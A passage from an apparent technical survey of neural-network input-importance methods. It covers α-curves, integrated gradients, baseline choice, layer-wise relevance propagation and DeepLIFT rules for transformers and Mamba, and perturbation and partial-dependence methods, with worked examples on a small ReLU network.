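The root mean square ranks x1 first, as Garson's index does. The slope for x1 is 2 at B and −2 at C. These cancel in the mean, but squaring removes their signs, much as Garson's index removes the signs of the weights. However, Garson's index removes the sign of each path separately, while the root mean square adds up the paths at each data point before squaring. At A, the two paths from x3 cancel and the two from x2 reinforce each other, so x2 scores well above x3, although Garson's index gives both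 25%. If both units were active at every data point, as they are at A, the root mean squares would be 0, 2 and 0, and the ranking would no longer resemble Garson's.

Pizarroso and colleagues found the same pairing on the iris data, where the task is to classify flowers into three species using four measurements. For the species setosa, the mean slopes looked similar to Olden's scores and the root mean squares to Garson's. Averaging over several outputs can also hide an effect, as it did in their results for petal length. The mean slopes for the three species were −0.07, −0.10 and 0.21, which average to 0.01, because a change that makes one species more likely makes the others less likely. The corresponding average of the root mean squares was 0.23.

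### α-curves

A root mean square can be small because an input matters little everywhere or because it matters a lot at only a few points. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, replace the single number with a curve. For each input they compute

Mᵢ(α) = ( (1/N) Σₙ |sᵢ(xₙ)|^α )^(1/α)

for values of α from 1 upwards. At α = 1 this is the average absolute slope and at α = 2 the root mean square. As α grows, the largest slopes dominate, and in the limit only the single largest one counts. The curve never falls. On the example network it gives:

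| Input | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2 |
| x2 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.46 | 2 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1 |

So x1 and x2 tie on average absolute slope and on largest slope, but x1 leads for values of α in between. Its lead in root mean square slope comes partly from the choice α = 2.

The paper's main demonstration uses the function Y = X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3, with 50,000 normally distributed samples and exact derivatives. The cube root is very steep near zero. X3 looks almost irrelevant when measured by the root mean square, but its α-curve rises quickly once α exceeds 4 and overtakes X2's curve. The paper concludes that X3 is locally important and warns against dropping such an input based on an average.

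X3 has a steep slope near zero but little effect on Y there. Its slope exceeds that of X2, which is 2, only when X3 is within about 0.002 of zero, as it is in roughly 90 of the 50,000 samples. Moving X3 across that whole interval changes Y by less than 0.03, whereas moving X2 from −1 to 1 changes Y by 4. The high end of an α-curve shows that the output is steep somewhere, but the distance over which it stays steep has to be checked separately.

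A flat α-curve means that the slope has the same size at all data points, which Pizarroso and colleagues interpret as a linear effect. Their theory assumes that the function has continuous second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks. The network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1), which computes the absolute value of x1, has slopes of 1 and −1, so its α-curve is flat at 1 even though the effect is not linear. The standard deviation from NeuralSens would reveal this because it keeps the signs of the slopes. Pizarroso and colleagues also acknowledge that a rising curve, like a large standard deviation, can come from either an interaction or a nonlinear effect.

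### Where slopes mislead

A slope describes what happens very close to a data point. The best-known trouble with this is saturation, where the output has responded to an input and then levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though the output is 1 only because x is no longer 0. Classifiers have this problem at their outputs, because a predicted probability close to 1 can barely rise. One precaution is to differentiate the class's score before the network converts it to a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the function under study as this score. Hidden units can still saturate even with this precaution.

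Saturation does more harm to explanations of single predictions than to summaries over a dataset. If some data points lie below x = 1, their slopes of 1 enter the root mean square. The summary fails too when no data lie on the steep part, and categorical inputs make this likely. Suppose that x can only be 0 or 1 and that a network computes

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

The output is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, so x determines it. Yet the slope is 0 at both values, because the function rises only between 0.25 and 0.75, so the mean, the root mean square and the whole α-curve are also 0. For a yes-or-no input, the difference f(1) − f(0) is a better measure than any derivative. Numbering several categories 1, 2 and 3 makes the slope even harder to interpret, because it then describes a small step from, say, forest towards farmland, in an arbitrary order.

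The opposite error occurs with x3 in the example network. The root mean square of its slope is 0.71, but x3 is 0 at every data point, so it cannot account for any difference between the predictions. The slope correctly describes what the function would do if x3 changed, but it may not be trustworthy if the network learned its weights from such data. Backpropagation computes the adjustment to a first-layer weight by multiplying an error signal by the input's value, so an input that is always 0 leaves its weights at their random starting values, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. The reported slope would then depend partly on those random values. Multiplying each root mean square by the input's standard deviation gives 1.00, 0.87 and 0 for the three inputs, which removes x3 from a ranking of what mattered in the data.

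### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' reply to saturation is to add up the slopes along the way from a baseline to the input instead of taking only the slope at the end. Their method, integrated gradients, produces an attribution. With x for the input and x′ for the baseline, input i gets

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1 (this α is unrelated to the one in the α-curves), the point in the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is how far input i moves from its baseline value.

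In the saturation example with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in f.

That agreement is general. Let g(α) be the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope for input i at that position. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on one side and the sum of the attributions on the other, so

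Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof works for ReLU networks too, because an isolated kink on the line does not affect an integral.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at evenly spaced points. In the saturation example, 5 points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. With a single point, at the input itself, the method reduces to *gradient × input*, the slope multiplied by the input's value, which gives 0 in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in output, the user should take more points.

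For the example network at the input (1, 1, 0), with an all-zero baseline, both hidden units are active along the whole line, so the slopes are always (0, 2, 0). Multiplying them by the distances (1, 1, 0) gives attributions of (0, 2, 0), which assign all the credit to x2 and add up to the output, 3 − 1 = 2.

Gradient × input gives the same answer here because the network uses ReLUs and has no biases. Shrinking all the inputs of such a network towards zero by the same factor switches no unit on or off, so the slope at the input is also the slope along the whole line from zero. Gradient × input therefore adds up to the output, although Sarpong and Commey write that this is true only for linear functions. When the network has biases, as in the saturation example, the two methods can differ.

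Because integrated gradients uses only slopes and the two end points, any two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. The rescaling of hidden units that shifted the weighted form of Garson's index between 25% and 75% does not change them. Other paths from the baseline to the input also have this invariance and the sum property, but they may divide the same total differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path guaranteed to treat interchangeable inputs alike.

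An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that this does not settle every case. Let f be the smaller of x1 and x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller, so it gets the full credit of 1 and x2 gets none. Moving x1 to its final value first and then x2 would give all the credit to x2, and averaging over the two orders would give each input a half. They admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

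Sundararajan and colleagues used the attributions to find a fault in a chemistry network, which is some evidence that the attributions are useful. Atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine the data on atoms with the data on pairs of atoms.

SmoothGrad addresses saturation by averaging the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. In the saturation example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the copies below x = 1, so the average slope at x = 2 is 0.16 instead of 0. The result depends on how much noise the user adds, and unlike integrated gradients, it does not account for the full rise of 1.

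### Choosing a baseline

An attribution explains the difference between two outputs, so changing the baseline changes the question. The example network shows how much this can matter. The table gives the integrated gradients for the input (1, 1, 0), whose output is 2, from five baselines, and its last row averages the results for A to D:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
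| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C (0, −1, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| D (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 2 |
| Average over A to D | 0 | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0 | 2 |

The network outputs 0 at both the all-zero baseline and D, so the total to divide among the inputs is the same. With the all-zero baseline, x2 gets all of it, but with D, x1 gets slightly more than x2. This is because the line from D starts where neither unit is active and passes through a region where only unit 1 is active, and the slope there is steeper for x1 than for x2.

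Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. An output of zero is not enough on its own, as the comparison with D shows. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros, although the result doesn't correspond to any real text.

An input that equals its baseline value does not change along the line from the baseline to the input, so its attribution is exactly 0. With an all-zero (black) baseline, black pixels therefore get no attribution, even if the network recognises the object by its dark parts. Using the mean of the data as the baseline causes the same problem for average values. Higgs and colleagues used the mean state as the baseline for their weather network, and all three inputs showed little importance around the centre of the region that the system moves through. They caution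 that a mean state that never occurs may be a poor baseline, because the network has not learned from anything like it. Points along the line can have the same problem, since they may combine values in ways that the training data never contained.

*Expected gradients* averages the attributions over baselines drawn from the data instead of picking one baseline, as in the last row of the table. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews this and related ways to make the result depend less on any single baseline. The averaged attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, so they explain how a case differs from the dataset as a whole. This comparison suits many uses, but it is still a choice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting of the method that carries assumptions about what it means for an input to be missing.

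The choice of baseline also changes measured quality on real images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a measure on which higher is better. The score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Showing this weakness helps the paper's case for a rival method, which varied less across the three baselines, but a near doubling from changing the baseline alone is hard to dismiss.

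### Automatic differentiation and complex architectures

The matrix product at the start of this section applies to MLPs. Most methods that use a network's internals need new derivations for networks with shared weights, skip connections or attention. Derivatives don't, because automatic differentiation computes them directly from the program that evaluates the network.

In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain why this works so widely. Each run of a program, however complicated, is a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, whose derivatives are known. The software records this sequence and applies the chain rule to it step by step. It can handle branches and loops because it records only the operations that the program carried out. New components, such as normalisation layers or attention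 mechanisms, consist of the same operations, so the existing software can differentiate them.

Backpropagation is a special case of this procedure. At point B of the example network, the forward run gives weighted sums of 1 and −1, hidden outputs of 1 and 0, and a final output of 1. The backward run starts from the final output, whose slope is 1 with respect to hidden unit 1's output and −1 with respect to hidden unit 2's. Passing back through the ReLUs keeps the 1 and turns the −1 into 0, since unit 2 is inactive. Multiplying by the first-layer weights then gives slopes of 2, 1 and 1 for the three inputs, all in one pass. Training normally computes only the slopes for the weights, but Baydin and colleagues note that the same pass can also compute those for the inputs.

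The computation needed for a full gradient barely depends on the number of inputs. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at a small multiple of one evaluation of the function, often about 4 to 5. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the *cheap gradient principle*, meaning that the ratio has an upper bound that does not grow with the number of variables. The method needs extra memory, because the backward run uses the intermediate values from the forward run. Someone who can only query the model has to estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time by a small step and measuring the change in the output. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels with one value each, that takes 10,001 evaluations. The result also depends on the step size, because a large step misses the curvature of the function and a tiny one loses the difference in rounding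 error.

Integrated gradients has the same advantage, since it needs only repeated calls to the gradient operation. Each gradient takes as much computation as 4 to 5 ordinary predictions, so using 20 to 300 points takes about as much as 80 to 1,500 predictions.

Plain gradients and integrated gradients are the main reason to qualify the claim that most importance methods are hard to apply to complex architectures. They depend on the inside of the model, but the software that trains the network already computes the derivatives they need. A user still needs access to the model's code and weights, and the function must have informative slopes. Baydin and colleagues point out that automatic differentiation does not account for anything that does not directly alter a numeric value. If a program returns 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, its slope is 0 on either side of zero, even though x alone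 determines the output.

Derivatives are still hard to interpret, and complex architectures can make this harder. A language model's output can't be differentiated with respect to a word, so the software differentiates with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word. The user then has to combine many slopes into one score per word, and the ranking can depend on whether the user adds them up, adds their absolute values or takes the largest. The software also returns a gradient for a saturated unit, a yes-or-no input or an input that never varied, and the user can't identify these cases from the gradient alone.

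## Passing the output back through the layers

Integrated gradients produces attributions that add up, but it needs the slopes at many points between a baseline and the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs only one backward pass. It divides the network's output among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share, called its *relevance*, among the units that feed it, and so on down to the inputs. Each division preserves the total, so the inputs' scores add up to the output. DeepLIFT, from 2017, divides the difference between the output and the output at a baseline in the same way.

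Both methods need a local rule for dividing relevance. Different rules can rank the inputs differently, and a rule that works for an MLP may fail on another kind of layer.

### The basic rule

Suppose that unit j has relevance Rⱼ and that aᵢ is the value it receives from unit or input i. The basic rule gives i the fraction of the relevance that its term aᵢwᵢⱼ makes up of the unit's weighted sum:

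Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

An activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. A bias counts as one more term in the denominator. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that the bias absorbs the relevance assigned to it, so the sum of the inputs' scores differs from the output by that amount.

At the input (1, 1, 0), the example network's hidden units produce 3 and 1, and the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The basic rule therefore gives unit 1 a relevance of 3 and unit 2 a relevance of −1. In unit 2, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1 to a weighted sum of 1, so their fractions of the sum are 2 and −1. Multiplying these by the unit's relevance of −1 gives −2 for x1 and 1 for x2. The table also shows a second rule, which counts only positive contributions in the hidden layer.

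| Hidden unit | Relevance | Basic rule (x1, x2, x3) | Positive contributions only (x1, x2, x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | −2, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Total | 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The basic rule gives scores of (0, 2, 0), the same as gradient × input. *RelP* (2025) notes that the two are equivalent for linear layers, and ReLUs preserve the equivalence.

When the terms of a sum nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero. At point A, the hidden units contribute 2 and −2 to the output, so the basic rule divides by zero. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant of the same sign to the denominator.

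### How the rule changes the ranking

The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions. In unit 2, x2's contribution is negative, so x1 receives the unit's whole relevance of −1 and the final scores become (1, 1, 0). If the output layer also uses the z⁺-rule, unit 1 receives all the relevance and the scores become (1.33, 0.67, 0). The scores add up to 2 in every case, but depending on the rule, x2 scores highest, x1 and x2 tie, or x1 scores highest.

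The γ-rule lies between the basic rule and the z⁺-rule. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. In the hidden layer of the example, this gives x1 a score of 2γ/(1 + 2γ) and x2 the rest. With γ = 0.25, the scores are 0.33 and 1.67. As γ grows, both approach 1.

The z⁺-rule can even credit an input that has no effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey warn of this possibility for some LRP rules, and a small network shows how it happens:

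f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2)

The first two terms sum to x1 + x2 and the last two sum to −x2, so the output is always x1. At x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, two hidden units are active, and each contributes 1 to the output. The z⁺-rule in the hidden layer assigns all of the first unit's relevance to x1 and all of the other's to x2, so each input scores 1. The basic rule correctly gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 0.

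People still use such rules because slopes in deep networks can be very noisy, and favouring positive contributions reduces the noise. Sarpong and Commey write that applying different rules to different layers gives empirically more faithful attributions than any single rule. The choice of rule therefore rests largely on experiments.

### DeepLIFT and the rescale rule

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). The method runs the network on both the input and a baseline and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. Let Δz be the difference in a hidden unit's weighted sum and Δy the difference in its output. The *rescale rule* gives the activation function the multiplier

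m = Δy / Δz

One method replaces the slope at a single point with the slope of a straight line between two points, the baseline and the actual input. This slope is called a multiplier. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each term is its weight. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes how multipliers combine like derivatives under the chain rule, where one multiplies them along each path and adds the products. An input's score is its combined multiplier times its difference from the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference in output.

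This solves the saturation problem for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose slope at x = 2 is 0. As x rises from a baseline of 0 to 2, the hidden unit's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. The two weights of −1 on the path multiply to 1, so x scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the network's output.

The rescale rule also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. For the function ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input gives x a score of 0 just below x = 10 but 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is 0.1 and the remaining −10 is assigned to the bias. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 0.1 at that point. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) cites a result that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline coincides with gradient × input and the simplest LRP rule if the activation functions pass through the origin. The ReLU(x − 10) example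 shows that the biases must also be zero.

The example network has no biases, so with an all-zero baseline DeepLIFT gives the scores (0, 2, 0) for the input (1, 1, 0). From baseline D, the sum in unit 1 rises from −2 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3. The sum in unit 2 rises from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The multipliers are therefore 3/5 and 1/3, and the scores are 1.07, 0.93 and 0, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods always agree for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline, which makes the average slope equal to Δy/Δz. In deeper networks the sums in later layers don't change at a constant rate, so the methods can differ.

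The 2017 paper proposes a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Users of DeepLIFT therefore choose both a baseline and a rule.

### Why products and normalisation need new rules

An MLP contains only weighted sums and activation functions. Many newer architectures also multiply input-dependent values together, or divide values by a quantity computed from them. With these operations, the basic rule, written as gradient × input, no longer preserves the total.

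For the product x1·x2 at (2, 3), the slope for x1 is 3 and the slope for x2 is 2, so gradient × input gives a total of 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, although the output is 6. For a product of three inputs, the total would be three times the output. If a network contains many such products in sequence, the excess grows with each one.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a list of values and divides by their standard deviation:

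yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without it, multiplying all the inputs by any positive number t leaves every yᵢ unchanged, so the derivative of the output f with respect to t is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative at t = 1 is Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, the sum of the gradient × input scores, so the scores must add up to zero whatever the output is.

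For example, LayerNorm turns the values 0, 3 and 6 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the network's output is the last of these, gradient × input gives the three inputs scores of 0, −0.41 and 0.41. Treating the standard deviation as a constant when computing the gradient gives 0, −0.41 and 1.63 instead, which add up to the output of 1.22.

The slopes are correct in both cases, so sensitivity analysis still works, but one can't interpret the products of slope and input as shares of the output.

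### Rules for transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses both operations. Its attention layers compute, for each position in a text, a weighted average of vectors from many positions:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢ

The attention weights pᵢⱼ also depend on the input. The network computes a matching score for each pair of positions and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each term in the sum is therefore a product of two quantities that vary with the input.

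*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) showed that gradient × input does not preserve total relevance through either attention or LayerNorm. In LayerNorm, only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance survives. The paper proposes treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass, which makes both layers linear so that the basic rule applies. A programmer can implement this by detaching those quantities from the gradient calculation and computing gradient × input as usual. The matching scores then receive no relevance, so the attribution accounts for the values that attention combines but not for how the network computed their weights.

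Ali and colleagues tested this by starting with a sentence of blank tokens and restoring the words from most to least relevant. They used the area under the curve to measure how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On short film reviews, random order scored 0.664 and gradient × input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the LayerNorm rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908, so nearly all the gain came from the LayerNorm rule. The combination also came first on the other eight datasets.

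Every component that relevance passes through needs a rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations lacked one for the activation functions in the transformer's MLP blocks.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, returned to the attention weights. Their method splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so x1·x2 = 6 gives 3 to each. It then sends the attention weights' half back through the softmax to the matching scores. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ′ the relevance of that weight, the softmax rule is

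Rᵢ = xᵢ ( Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′ )

This rule does not preserve the total among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because when all N scores are zero, the softmax still outputs weights of 1/N, which act like a bias. For normalisation layers, they arrived at the same treatment as Ali and colleagues.

In their main test, they remove inputs from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measure the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better. For question answering, they instead check how often the most relevant token is in the correct answer. They call the method of Ali and colleagues CP-LRP.

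| Model and task | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews (area) | 0.12 | 1.23 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia (area) | 0.18 | 4.05 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions (accuracy) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (accuracy) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The gain was largest for Mixtral, which has extra softmax and multiplication steps because it routes each token to a few of its subnetworks. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, AttnLRP barely beat CP-LRP and tied with a method based on attention weights and gradients.

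Achtibat and colleagues also tested an image transformer. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule in the linear layers and 6.06 with the γ-rule, while AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19. Most of the improvement thus came from the γ-rule, which applies to ordinary weighted sums, and the new attention rules added only 0.13.

### Rules for Mamba

Mamba, a competitor to the transformer, processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward in a hidden state hₜ. At each step it computes

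hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The matrices Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the input, so this step again multiplies quantities that both vary. It therefore needed its own analysis, even though rules for attention already existed. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found three places where gradient × input changes the total and treated each separately:

- The activation function SiLU computes x·σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They hold σ(x) constant.
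- In the state-space step above, they hold all three matrices constant.
- A later gate multiplies the step's output by another signal computed from the input. They hold half of the product constant, which halves the slopes and removes the doubling. At (2, 3) this gives 3 + 3 = 6.

On an image model, MambaLRP scored 4.715 in a removal test like that of Achtibat and colleagues, compared with 2.548 for an earlier set of LRP rules, 1.217 for integrated gradients and −0.018 for gradient × input. MambaLRP's score fell to 0.144 without the state-space rule, but only to 4.022 without the gate rule and 4.618 without the SiLU rule. A single missing rule can therefore ruin the result, and it is hard to know in advance which rules matter this much.

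### Preserving the total does not settle the shares

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores from the equal split depend on the order in which a program does its multiplications. Let x1 = 2, x2 = 3 and x3 = 4, so that the product is 24. A program that computes (x1·x2)·x3 first splits the relevance into 12 for x3 and 12 for the bracket, then divides the bracket's 12 equally, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Splitting the relevance among all three factors at once would give 8 each.

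You and colleagues then trained a small attention network without a softmax on images of digits. In such a network, one can change the order of the matrix multiplications without changing the function it computes. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas those of integrated gradients agreed perfectly.

They also compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one word is masked. On short film reviews, the average correlation with these scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the figures were 0.26 and 0.25. These results appear to favour CP-LRP, but AttnLRP was slightly ahead in a removal test on the short reviews, with 0.83 against 0.79. Integrated gradients had correlations of about zero on both sets of reviews, despite its perfect agreement across the two digit networks. The text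 experiments used only one model, BERT, and masking words may produce inputs unlike its training data.

Leave-one-out is also a difficult standard for any method that preserves the total. In the product above, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the three leave-one-out scores add up to 72 and cannot be matched by attributions that add up to 24.

Skip connections only add branches together, but they still require a choice about how to divide relevance between the branches. If one branch contributes 3 and the other −1, the basic rule divides the total of 2 into 3 and −1. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which applies LRP to a weather model, divides it equally, giving 1 and 1. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, suggest dividing in proportion to absolute values, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation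 Property for ResNet* (2024) is devoted to preserving the total in ResNet, a well-known image network with skip connections.

The choice can reverse a ranking. The example network's output at (1, 1, 0) is also the sum of 3 and −1. If a program computed it as an addition and split it in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms, the hidden units would have relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The basic rule in the hidden layer would then give x1 a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and x2 a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This swaps the scores of x1 and x2 in (0, 2, 0) and keeps the same total.

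Even a complete set of rules for a transformer's layers may not account for position. *Revisiting LRP*, whose subtitle calls positional attribution the missing ingredient, points out that transformers receive information about each token's position along with the token itself, and that earlier rules did not treat this information separately. Position can matter in practice. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, used LRP on models that identify a cell's type, some of which read a list of the cell's genes sorted from most to least active. The scores picked out known marker genes better than gene activity alone did. They were also concentrated at the start of the list, which the researchers caution could reflect either informative genes or a reliance on position.

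### Rules for operations instead of layers

Programmers keep inventing new kinds of layer that need their own rules, so researchers have recently written rules for the operations used to build layers instead. Lee and Millan Arias defined rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks, including transformers and Mamba, without code for any particular model. In a removal test on the image network VGG, their method scored 1.77 and a specialised implementation scored 1.69. They report equivalent results on an image transformer.

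The approach resembles automatic differentiation, but LRP needs information that a gradient calculation doesn't keep. The slope of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so the software doesn't need to store their values. An LRP rule needs those values to divide the relevance. Lee and Millan Arias had to add a mechanism that postpones the division until it can recover the values from elsewhere in the calculation. The order of multiplications also matters more when LRP is applied to individual operations, since two programs for the same layer may use different operations.

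*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) deals with image transformers that restrict attention to small windows or merge neighbouring patches. It reduces the operations to four types: linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. AttnLRP has no rules for some of these steps, and using raw gradients instead made relevance collapse to zero or grow several times too large in five such networks. The resulting pictures still highlighted the right objects, so a user who looked only at them would not have noticed the problem. Comparing the sum of the scores with the output reveals it, but does not show which of (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0) is correct, since both have the same sum.

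With the four rules in place, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 97% of cases for one network, EfficientViT, compared with 55% for competing methods. This is weak evidence, because Nishankar and colleagues also found that a fixed central blob does extremely well on datasets of large, centred objects. HiLRP's scores also kept a stable relation to the output across the window-based and patch-merging designs, which is a stronger result.

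How much work it takes to handle rearrangements depends on the implementation. Some image transformers shift the grid of patches between layers, which changes positions but not values. Automatic differentiation handles this shift correctly, and so does HiLRP, because it computes its scores through modified gradients. The Aurora study used explicit LRP rules, so it needed a separate step to return each score to its original place on the weather map. HiLRP does not yet cover some hybrids of convolution and attention, and it would need a fifth rule for Mamba's state-space step.

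## Changing the inputs or retraining without them

A user can measure an input's importance without relevance rules by changing that input, running the network again, and recording how the output or error changes. The user can also remove the input and train a new network. Both procedures are model-agnostic, so they work the same way on an MLP, a transformer or a random forest.

Several of these methods come from the neural-network literature of the 1990s. Pizarroso and colleagues trace one to Lek and colleagues (1996) and another to Scardi and Harding (1999). Those researchers worked with small MLPs, but their methods don't use the networks' structure.

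### Adding noise to one input

The simplest method adds random noise to one input, leaves the others as they are, and measures how much the error rises. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek included it in their 2003 comparison of seven methods.

For the example network, suppose the true values equal the network's outputs, so the error starts at zero, and the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. At point B, adding noise to x1 changes the output from 1 to 1.2 or 0.8, giving a squared error of 0.04. The error is the same at C and zero at A and D, so the mean is 0.02. The means for x2 and x3 are 0.015 and 0.005.

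Each input's score is the square of its root mean square slope (2, 1.5 or 0.5) multiplied by the variance of the noise, 0.01. Adding small noise therefore measures the same thing as the derivative summary without computing derivatives, and has the same weaknesses with yes-or-no inputs and with inputs that never vary, such as x3. Larger noise can reach steep parts of the function that the slope misses, so the result depends on how much noise the user adds.

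### Profiles and partial dependence

Lek's profile method varies one input across its range while holding all the others at a fixed quantile, such as their minimum, median or maximum, and draws one curve for each quantile. In the example network, the curve for x1 is flat at 0 when the other inputs are at their medians, so a user who drew only that curve would conclude that x1 has no effect. When the others are at their maximums (x2 = 1 and x3 = 0), the output rises from 0 at x1 = −0.5 to 2 at x1 = 0.5.

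The second curve passes through the point (1, 1, 0), which is not in the data. Pizarroso and colleagues list such points as the method's main drawback. They also describe a modification by Beck that holds the other inputs at the centres of clusters in the data, though the user then has to choose how to cluster the data.

A partial dependence plot uses the data points themselves. It sets one input to the same value v at every data point and averages the outputs:

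PDᵢ(v) = (1/N) Σₙ f(xₙ with input i set to v)

Setting x1 to 1 at the four points gives outputs of 0, 2, −2 and 0, which average to 0. The average is also 0 for every other value of x1, so the curve for x1 is flat, while the curve for x2 rises in a straight line from −1 to 1. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves plot each data point separately, which reveals effects that cancel out in the average. As x1 goes from −1 to 1, the curve for B rises from 0 to 2 and the curve for C falls from 0 to −2.

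### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after shuffling an input. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the user can measure the error on either the training data or separate test data.

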